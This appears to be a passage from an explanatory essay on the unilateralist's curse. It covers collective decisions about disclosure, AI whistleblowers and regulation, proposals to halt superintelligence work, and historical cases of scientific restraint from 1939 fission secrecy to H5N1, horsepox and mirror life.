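In the notes to their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues suggest an imagined vote as a solution. The scientists suppose that outsiders understand the method, then ask whether most of them would want it released in the actual world, where few people know it. The question has to be about the actual world because releasing a method that everyone already knew would do no further harm. The weakness of this approach is that the scientists whose judgment is in doubt also have to imagine the vote.

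A small panel sworn to secrecy could hold a real vote, but each member briefed could also disclose the secret. Suppose disclosure is worth −1 and five people already know the secret. If everyone acts on their own judgment, briefing five assessors raises the chance of a mistaken disclosure from 57.8% to 82.2%. The group should brief only people who have agreed to abide by the vote, and tell them no more than they need. For example, an assessor can often watch a model succeed at a dangerous task without receiving a copy of its answer. The group might also exchange numerical estimates and keep the method secret, but then it could not check whether an estimate rested on a mistake.

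### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 a large group of scientists and public figures proposed a rule for deciding collectively whether to develop superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing it, to stay in force at least until a broad consensus of scientists holds that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public gives it strong support. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon.

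Its wording is stricter than it may first appear. The prohibition covers development, so it would apply long before anyone proposed a release. Scientists would have to agree that the work *will* be done safely, so proof that a safe method existed wouldn't be enough if developers might not use it. The text also doesn't require anyone to lift the prohibition once both conditions are met.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, wrote that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a fair account of its purpose, but the text calls for a "prohibition", which would last as long as scientists remained divided. The burden of proof lies entirely on those who want to build. This resembles a rule near the bottom of the voting table, with few disasters and many missed benefits.

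Whether such a strict rule is justified depends on how many times worse it is to continue wrongly than to stop wrongly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes both errors for a proposed treaty to halt work towards superintelligence. A government that wrongly continues risks human extinction, while one that wrongly stops gives up economic, medical and military benefits and may fall behind countries that didn't sign. If a halt mostly delays the benefits, that ratio could easily exceed 4,200, and then even a unanimous panel of five like the one above would not be enough. Anyone who expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway will put the ratio much lower, because the halt then prevents less harm.

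The Statement doesn't define consensus or specify who would determine that it exists. The standard can't be agreement on everything. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, help researchers reach consensus by learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The proposal makes debate and uncertainty central, and doesn't assume that researchers can or should agree on every subject. But a body drawn from AI researchers would probably share some of the builders' bias, because people who think the whole project is unwise have less reason to join the field.

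The first condition is far from met on any reasonable definition. About half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. The Statement's page shows 71,390 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters appears to give 134,015, but neither figure measures consensus because neither includes the people who read the text and declined to sign.

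In a usable test, named assessors would answer a specific question, such as whether the chance of a catastrophe from a particular project is below 0.1%. The number who must agree would be set in advance, and the assessors would record their answers and reasons before seeing one another's. Their evidence should also come from several independent kinds of test.

There is less evidence about public support. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* cites a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. Agreeing with the Statement means supporting the prohibition, whereas lifting it would require support for building superintelligence, so the poll suggests that the second condition isn't met either. It doesn't show what level of support would be "strong", or whether a majority in one country could accept the risk for everybody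 else.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for a halt, gives a more definite version. It lists conditions for ending a halt that could include a record, built up over years, of solving alignment problems, established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Requiring a track record is valuable because it tests the experts' judgment as well as counting how many agree, though success with weaker systems may not carry over to much stronger ones.

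They would give control of the agreement to a council that starts with the United States and China and could expand later. They prefer few decision-makers because that keeps the agreement flexible. If ending the halt required both governments to approve, and their errors were independent and of the size used above, they would wrongly end it 2.5% of the time and wrongly keep it 29% of the time. A panel of five that required four approvals would lower those rates to 0.3% and 18%. The three extra members would be most useful if they came from countries that weren't trying to build superintelligence themselves.

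## When is it right to act alone?

Any rule that makes people defer to a group will sometimes stop someone who is right when everybody else is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that the principle of conformity would have done more good than harm in the past, because mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress.

The main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, to the press. Other people were cleared to read the documents, and presumably most of them thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

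*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, turns this into a general case against conformity. It adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, who tried to make his fellow doctors wash their hands; Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. The essay argues that people already have strong reasons not to act alone. They are loyal to their friends, they tend to agree with whoever is around them, and dissenters can lose promotions, funding or their freedom. A principle of conformity would add to this pressure, so people who want to stop an act should have to identify the specific harm it would do.

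How much pressure is too much depends on how many people could act. Suppose a hundred people know a secret, and each independently estimates the value of disclosing it, with errors of standard deviation 1. Some who favor disclosure are too afraid to go ahead.

| Share of those in favor who act | Harmful disclosure (−1) happens | Good disclosure (+1) never happens |
|---|---|---|
| All | almost always | almost never |
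| 1 in 10 | 79.8% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 40 | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 14.7% | 43.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 91.9% |

If good and harmful disclosures are equally common and matter equally, the group does best when about one person in forty acts. If fear stops nine people in ten, the case for more restraint is still strong, but if it stops 999 in 1,000, telling people to defer more would mostly keep useful secrets hidden. Nobody has measured where real organizations fall in this table.

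Fear is also a poor way to select who acts alone, because it favors people who can withstand the consequences over people with good evidence. Ten of the careful agents described earlier, who act only on very high estimates, make far fewer mistakes of both kinds than the frightened hundred in any row. It would be better to protect dissenters from punishment and expect strong evidence from them.

### How good is the historical evidence?

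Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember unilateralists' successes better than their failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. That is plausible, but there is also no record of the good that people failed to do because they were afraid. The known cases are therefore biased in both directions, and nobody has properly counted them.

They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote, since many outsiders might have wanted the documents published. But someone who can choose the voters can usually find a group that agrees with him. He needs a reason for choosing them that doesn't depend on how they would vote, such as that they will bear the consequences.

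Bostrom and colleagues' best reply is that the curse can be real even if unilateralists have done more good than harm. If other pressures held people back too much, the curse would have pushed the group towards the right amount of action. They think this balance has changed in science, where scholars once deferred heavily to the Church but now win prizes for being first.

Some famous dissenters weren't in the unilateralist situation the model describes, because they didn't share an aim with the people around them. A commenter on the LessWrong essay makes this point about the Pentagon Papers, noting that most of the people who chose not to leak them had taken part in the conduct the papers revealed. Tubman and the slaveholders had no common aim either. Semmelweis is a harder case, because the doctors who rejected handwashing also wanted their patients to live. But he could try handwashing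 on one ward, count the deaths and stop if it failed. Petrov acted alone to avoid setting off something irreversible.

These cases are good reasons to protect dissent, but much weaker reasons to take a large, irreversible risk when people who share one's aims object.

Inside an AI company, money, prestige and competition encourage launches, while confidentiality agreements and the possible loss of shares discourage warnings. The essay's argument therefore supports an employee who wants to give a warning much more than it supports a company that wants to release a system.

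### When institutions catch the mistake

Armstrong gives another reason not to worry about every lone actor, which is that institutions catch many individual mistakes. Most cities could probably afford to spray sulfates into the stratosphere, but it seems very unlikely that one would do so while the rest of the world objected. Countries negotiate such matters at length and share information in the process. Markets even benefit from overconfidence, because society gains when founders keep trying, though most new ventures fail.

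He makes exceptions for tail risks (unlikely but extreme disasters), weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he expected future AI, though not the AI of 2016, to fall under all three. Societies prepare badly for disasters that rarely happen. With little data, people also rely on models whose results vary widely, which makes the curse worse. His example of weak regulation is leaded gasoline, which was introduced in the 1920s, when governments weren't equipped to control pollution. New technologies often have no rules at all.

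The median researcher puts the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at 10%, which is too high to call a tail risk. AI still fits the first exception because institutions have not yet learned what to prepare for from a comparable disaster.

Regulation has changed the most. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to publish transparency reports (Mondaq, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer earning $500 million, the level at which stricter duties begin.

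These rules make developers reveal more about risk, but developers don't need the state's permission to launch a model. In Congress, bills on the safety of the most advanced models have bipartisan support, though Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business leaders' group was still asking for the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. AI regulation is therefore stronger than in 2016, but American law still has nothing like the drug trials that would catch a malaria researcher's mistake.

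AI also still counts as a new technology because, although chatbots are familiar by now, agents that work unsupervised for long periods are not. Armstrong worries less about a new product if someone can quickly correct its faults. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

### The heckler's veto

A heckler's veto occurs when one person stops another from speaking by objecting loudly or getting an authority to step in. In *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, Davis (2020) points out that someone who blocks an initiative alone can be as much a unilateralist as someone who launches one.

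If any one of five reviewers can stop the publication of a useful safety result, each has a veto, like the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A reviewer who invokes the unilateralist's curse to silence a colleague should therefore check whether the other reviewers agree, because if they don't, the reviewer may be the one overriding the group.

Davis suggests that a voting system like LessWrong's, where readers can downvote posts, may deter people from publishing harmful information. This works only if readers recognize the danger, and those who have already read a secret will still know it.

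The unilateralist's curse can apply to stopping a launch as well as to launching. If an employee leaks documents to force an AI company to cancel a launch, and succeeds, one person's estimate of the danger has decided the matter. If employees' errors are independent, the most worried of a thousand will on average overestimate the danger by more than three times the typical error. A leak that includes technical secrets may also help someone else build the system.

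### Speaking and releasing

Most warnings leave the decision to other people, who can ask for evidence, disagree or do nothing. Another commenter on the LessWrong essay observes that a piece of writing has little effect unless an audience accepts it. A released system, however, can harm people who never agreed to its release. An employee therefore needs much less certainty to give a warning than a developer needs to release a system.

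The difference between speaking and acting disappears when the words themselves are dangerous. Explaining how to make a weapon is speech, but it also gives listeners the means to make one. But an employee can usually say that a model helps people make weapons without repeating the model's instructions.

It also matters whether a mistake can be corrected. A false warning may damage a company's reputation and make people less attentive to later warnings, but others can rebut it. A stolen model or published method stays available even if the person who released it regrets it.

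The slogan "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", from the same comment thread, fits these distinctions because agreement within a company is less informative when the company discourages dissent.

### Employees who warn the public

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal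 acts, and the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, before his shares began vesting at six months. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried about what the company might do as the pressure grew.

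Coxon's warning does well on both tests. He argued about risk without publishing a dangerous method, and anyone could answer him. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development, but Congress would still have to pass it.

People who hear a warning should allow for the curse too. In a company with many employees, somebody will probably be alarmed enough to resign even if the danger is modest, so one resignation is weak evidence of serious danger. It counts for more when colleagues who have seen the same evidence agree. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly said Coxon was correct. The silence of other employees is hard to interpret when they could lose their jobs for speaking.

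Three weeks later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, but that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

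OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement that appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it says that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information and that an internal investigation found a breach beyond what they had described. It also says it will still bring in outside assessors. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, objects that OpenAI has published no evidence for the accusation. Koch, Turner and Scorah all support AI whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral, but they are right that outsiders can't check the company's account.

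Either account could be true. A company has good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles dangerous information, but "mishandling information" is also a convenient charge against someone who tells an outside investigator too much. If only the company knows what happened, its remaining staff may reasonably fear that the charge is a pretext. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three warned OpenAI's safety leadership in a letter that the firings were already having this effect.

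### What American law protects

Unlike the older laws that did not protect the 2024 signatories, California's 2026 law covers some dangers that aren't illegal. It protects "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Once an employee shows a violation in court, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions.

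However, the statute covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to METR or the press. If the OpenAI researchers went to court, their internal warnings would probably help them more than their conversations with METR.

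In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a secure portal, anonymously if they wish (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* explains that she can already use laws on data security and hacking, and that a state AI safety law will add to her powers from January 2027. Her request did not itself create a new protection against dismissal.

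A federal bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The bill was still pending in November 2026, although Grassley had tried to speed it through in late September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A Utah bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

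### Could a regulator decide instead?

A protected channel to a regulator lets any employee raise an alarm without letting that employee decide whether to halt a launch. Suppose five employees can each force a company to halt a launch by going public, and the halt would do more harm than good (V* = −1). At least one of them forces it 57.8% of the time. If they can only report to a regulator, which makes its own estimate with independent errors of the same size, the harmful halt happens only when at least one employee and the regulator both misjudge it. The probability of that is 57.8% × 15.9%, or about 9.2%.

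However, the regulator would reject a worthwhile halt 15.9% of the time, whereas the five employees would almost never miss one. A panel of five independent assessors voting by majority would make both kinds of error less often than the regulator, approving a harmful halt 1.8% of the time and rejecting a worthwhile one 3.1% of the time. A good channel can therefore keep most of the benefit of dissent while removing most of the danger of acting alone.

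However, the regulator has to gather its own evidence. If it only reads the employee's account, it is likely to repeat the employee's mistakes. It also needs the expertise to judge the evidence and the power to act in time. An attorney general who can seek a penalty after a violation may be unable to stop a dangerous launch that breaks no law.

Ellsberg's case shows another limit, since he would have been reporting to the government whose conduct the documents exposed. When a report would go to the accused, or the regulator ignores a serious report, an employee has a good reason to warn the public. The warning should leave out any details that would help someone cause the harm.

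## What happened when physicists and biologists faced the problem?

In early 1939 physicists in several countries realized that uranium might be used to make a bomb, and they had to decide how much to make public. Biologists have since faced similar decisions about engineered genes, a bird flu virus, a relative of smallpox and a form of life that doesn't exist yet. These cases are the best available evidence on whether scientists will all hold back when any one laboratory could go ahead.

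### Uranium, and who knew about it

Physicists learned in January 1939 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split (a fission) released more neutrons, these could split further nuclei, and the chain reaction might cause an enormous explosion. Anyone who counted the neutrons would get a first indication of whether a bomb was possible.

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) names two groups working on this question in early 1939, one led by Frédéric Joliot in Paris and one at Columbia University in New York that included Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. But at least one more person was working on it. Joseph Rotblat did the crucial experiment in Warsaw within a week, according to *Joseph Rotblat* (Finney, 2007). A physicist in 1939 had little hope of counting everyone who could act, since even a historian with access to the archives can miss someone.

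Rotblat saw at once that a bomb might follow. Rotblat (1985) recalled that he put the idea out of his mind, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptom of a fatal disease". But he feared that German scientists would have fewer scruples, and he changed his mind when war broke out in September. By then he was in Liverpool, working under James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. The US Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* dates their conversation about a bomb to November 1939. Three days later Chadwick told him that they would start the necessary research in secret.

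Bostrom and colleagues present this as a possible case of the curse, in which Rotblat "unilaterally triggered" Britain's bomb project. That probably overstates his role. Finney thinks it is unclear whether Rotblat gave Chadwick the idea or Chadwick already had it, and Weart reports that another physicist, George Thomson, had decided to warn the British government that spring. Rotblat's story is better evidence that a private decision to keep quiet may last only until events change someone's estimate.

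Rotblat's estimate later changed again. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. He left Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up on building one. The work continued because many of his colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work or had come to think it could end the war with Japan.

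### Szilard's pact and the refusal from Paris

Szilard, who had thought about chain reactions since 1933, wanted a firmer arrangement than private silence. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists were unenthusiastic. Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Szilard raised secrecy with him in 1939.

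Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that the cautious course was to play down the possibility, whereas Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and prepare. Fermi also regarded publication as part of scientific morality. By mid-March the Columbia group had found that fission releases neutrons, and Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi again. Fermi agreed to go along with a majority, and the group asked the journal Physical Review to delay its papers.

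On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would wait to print them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists agreed to support the plan. Niels Bohr in Denmark doubted it would work but went along with it, and a group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers.

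Joliot refused. In early April he cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, then cabled again to say he would publish. He believed in open science, he expected somebody else to publish if he didn't, and his team needed credit to raise money for nuclear power. The approach had also been clumsy. Szilard's first letter, in February, had promised a cable that never came, and as far as the French knew, only two refugees were behind the plan. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them.

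The French made matters worse by misunderstanding a February announcement from a Washington group. They had read that the group had already announced the neutrons, but the announcement concerned a harmless side effect. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter that *Physical Review* had printed before all the Americans had joined the plan. Weart's explanation is better supported because he quotes the cables.

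Joliot therefore acted from a mixture of honest error, principle and competition, and the curse explains only part of his decision. But his situation fit the model, because a pact of silence fails if a single laboratory stays out. If ten laboratories are each 90% likely to join, all ten will join only about 35% of the time.

On April 22 Nature published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Within weeks three German scientists wrote to their government about uranium. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in Britain and Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

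### Withholding papers, 1940–1946

American physicists eventually kept their results secret. Szilard started with his own paper on how a nuclear reactor might work, asking Physical Review in February 1940 to hold it. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, since they had no established reputation. The government's uranium committee left the matter to the scientists.

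That spring Fermi and a student measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. It absorbs very few, so a reactor could use carbon to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, sided with Szilard. German scientists later made the same measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable, and turned to a very rare form of hydrogen, of which they never had enough. Withholding the result may therefore have slowed the German program considerably, though this can't be tested.

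In May Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new bomb material, later named plutonium. On June 15, however, Physical Review printed a paper from Berkeley describing the first step in making it. Its authors had not seen the connection to a bomb. In Liverpool, Rotblat did see it and reasoned that the resulting element would probably undergo fission. People who share an aim can still disclose a secret if they don't recognize it, and no rule for weighing harms and benefits would help with that.

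The Berkeley paper brought protests from as far away as Britain and strengthened the case for a system that Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was setting up. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to a committee meeting in April 1940, while Weart dates it to about the beginning of June. Journal editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about publishing, and he circulated them among a few physicists and then told the editors whether to print them. Breit promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates. The system had no legal force, but Smyth calls it "very successful". Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the system six months earlier, before Germany overran France.

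The promise of later credit mattered, and the physicists kept it. In March 1946 John Tate, the editor of Physical Review, prepared to print 18 withheld papers and letters, including two on the discovery of plutonium that Glenn Seaborg and others had submitted in early 1941. Tate asked the president of the American Physical Society whether to stop, then consulted a former head of the declassification committee, according to letters reproduced in APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Both favored checking with others, though the former committee head told Tate he had no legal duty to do so. Many of the papers appeared that April, and Seaborg shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

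This success is a limited precedent for restraint, because the physicists who kept their fission work secret from their enemies were also helping to build the bomb. Such secrets also did not last forever. In the late 1970s, as Bostrom and colleagues recount, staff at The Progressive magazine worked out how the hydrogen bomb functions and published it. Probably only four governments had known, and each had chosen not to reveal it.

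### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg lectured in Sicily on combining DNA from a bacterial virus with DNA from a monkey tumor virus. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes his recollection that about eighty people then argued over the hazards until midnight. As the methods spread, any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory could have tried such experiments.

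The technique promised new drugs, such as insulin made by bacteria, but it might also create a new disease by accident. Some biologists thought the danger was worth accepting. At an earlier meeting on virus research, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale warned that researchers would lose time and grants if they took precautions. He argued that people who believed in curing cancer should "accept some risk".

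In April 1974 Berg met a small group of colleagues, including James Watson, at MIT. In a letter that *Science* printed on July 26, they asked for a moratorium until an international conference could assess the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone complied, despite many protests. The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines under which the work could resume.

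Berg (1995) also wrote that the moratorium was "universally observed". The two accounts use the same words, so they may not be independent, and no inspectors checked laboratories. Still, a breach would have been hard to hide for long, because biologists do such experiments to publish the results.

The moratorium probably held mainly because scientists gave up little by obeying it. It lasted only about seven months, and everyone knew what would end it. The people asking for the delay also led the field and were giving up experiments of their own, so nobody could accuse them of holding rivals back. Few companies yet had money at stake, and Genentech, the first major company founded on the technique, didn't open until 1976.

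Self-interest helped too. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's explanation that researchers feared a public debate would place "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology, so restraint was partly a way to let scientists keep control of the decision. In the model's terms, the biologists had little conflict of interest over a short delay, and their remaining disagreement was about facts they could discuss at a conference.

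They could do this partly because they kept the question narrow. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) counts some 150 people at Asilomar, mostly American scientists, with 16 journalists and some company and government representatives. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained that threat. Containment guidelines can prevent an accident but do little to stop someone who wants to cause harm.

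### Flu viruses that spread between ferrets

In 2011 two groups independently produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one group, in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Few laboratories had the viruses, skills and secure rooms for such work.

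Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that publishing the mutations would help health officials recognize a dangerous strain in nature. Their critics feared that someone would copy the viruses or let one escape. Since the US government had funded the work, it asked for advice from an expert panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In December 2011 the board recommended that Science and Nature print the main findings without the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

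On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research. In March the board considered revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and supported Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June. The pause lasted until January 2013, when the researchers declared it over in countries that had settled the conditions for such work.

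The pause shows that a small, visible field can stop together and stay stopped for longer than it first promised. But both groups had already made the viruses that caused the alarm, so it delayed only further experiments. The board's reversal is harder to judge. Its members had new information, which is a good reason to change one's mind. But a panel that can reconsider a refusal but not an approval will tend to end up approving, because nobody can take back a published method.

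### One laboratory, one journal and horsepox

According to a summary of Koblentz's *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020), the virologist David Evans and his team recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA they ordered through the mail. Other skilled virologists could presumably have done the same. Doctors eradicated smallpox by 1980, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are supposed to hold the virus.

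Tonix Pharmaceuticals paid for the work. KPBS (2018) reports that Seth Lederman, a drug company executive, wanted horsepox because it might lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar, finds in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (2018) that the scientific case for such a vaccine is weak and the business case is weaker.

Experts also disagreed about the danger. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) calls the work the first synthesis of any virus in the smallpox family and argues that its methods would apply directly to smallpox. *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, by DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, concludes that such work remains technically hard even with the horsepox paper published, which limits who could misuse it. Both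 can be right, because a published method may be useless to an amateur but save a trained virologist months of trial and error.

One group chose to synthesize horsepox, and PLOS One published the experiment on January 19, 2018, without anyone organizing a vote, a moratorium or a conference. A month later, Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagined a hundred scientists, one of whom pursues research that all of them ought to leave alone. If each has a 1% chance of misjudging the research, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 63%.

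Having many journals can raise the risk in the same way. In 1940 nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office, so he could hold back almost all of them. If one journal rejects a virologist's paper, the virologist can send it to another, so only one editor has to be willing to publish it.

The horsepox case fits the unilateralist's curse well but not perfectly. The vaccine's supporters may have sincerely overestimated its benefits, which would be the kind of error the model describes. But Tonix also stood to profit if the vaccine succeeded, and DiEuliis and colleagues point out that it might have qualified for priority review by the US drug regulator, a government incentive. A private sponsor with such a motive may support work that a public funder would refuse.

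Two years later, in January 2020, Tonix announced that it had synthesized vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz observes that hardly anybody seemed to notice. Public criticism after the first case had evidently not created a lasting barrier.

### Stopping mirror life before anyone can make it

Many of the molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout, so immune systems and predators might fail to attack it. Nobody can build one yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some scientists say doing so is more than ten years away and would be very expensive.

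*Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), a set of workshop slides, cites a 1992 letter in Science and a 2010 magazine article that raised the danger of mirror life. But scientists did not organize a working group until 2024. In December of that year, 38 of them published a warning in Science alongside a long technical report. They recommended, in a passage that GMWatch reproduces, that "research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria not be permitted" and that funders refuse to support it. They would make an exception only if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous, and they did not think built-in safeguards were enough.

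Some of the scientists who warned against mirror life had worked towards it themselves, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Their warning carries more weight than one from outsiders because they were giving up their own project and knew how it might succeed.

Since then, the dispute has mostly been about where to stop. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can make many of them without coming close to making a living cell. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory builds such molecules, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. In *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, he and others call a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature. A ban on making the final organism would barely affect their current work, which could end if the ban covered every step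 towards it.

The Biologist reports that several US funders have confirmed they won't pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or have told synthetic biologists to avoid enabling it. The Institut Pasteur and the University of Manchester, among others, have held meetings or talks on the risks. The scientists' new organization, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop. It opened in September 2025 and covered how to govern the technical milestones on the way to a mirror bacterium.

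These steps still depend on people choosing to cooperate. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, urge the US government to start early on legislation and treaties because they take so long. Those who issued the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. That is encouraging, but it says little about whether restraint will hold once a laboratory could succeed and expects to gain from it.

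### Why restraint held in some cases

The table compares the cases on the conditions most likely to have mattered. Fission appears twice because the attempts of 1939 and 1940 went differently.

| Case | Who could act | Gatekeepers | Commercial stakes | Ease of detecting a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A few laboratories in several countries | Separate journals in each country | Hopes for nuclear power | Easy, since a breach meant publishing | One refusal ended the pact |
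| Fission, from 1940 | American laboratories | Editors, advised by one committee | Small during the war | Easy | Most sensitive papers stayed secret |
| Recombinant DNA | Many biology laboratories | Leaders of the field, public funders | Small at first | Fairly easy once authors published | The moratorium held for seven months |
| H5N1 | A small number of specialists | Two journals, a funder and its advisers | Small | Hard inside a laboratory | Both papers appeared in full during a year's pause in new experiments |
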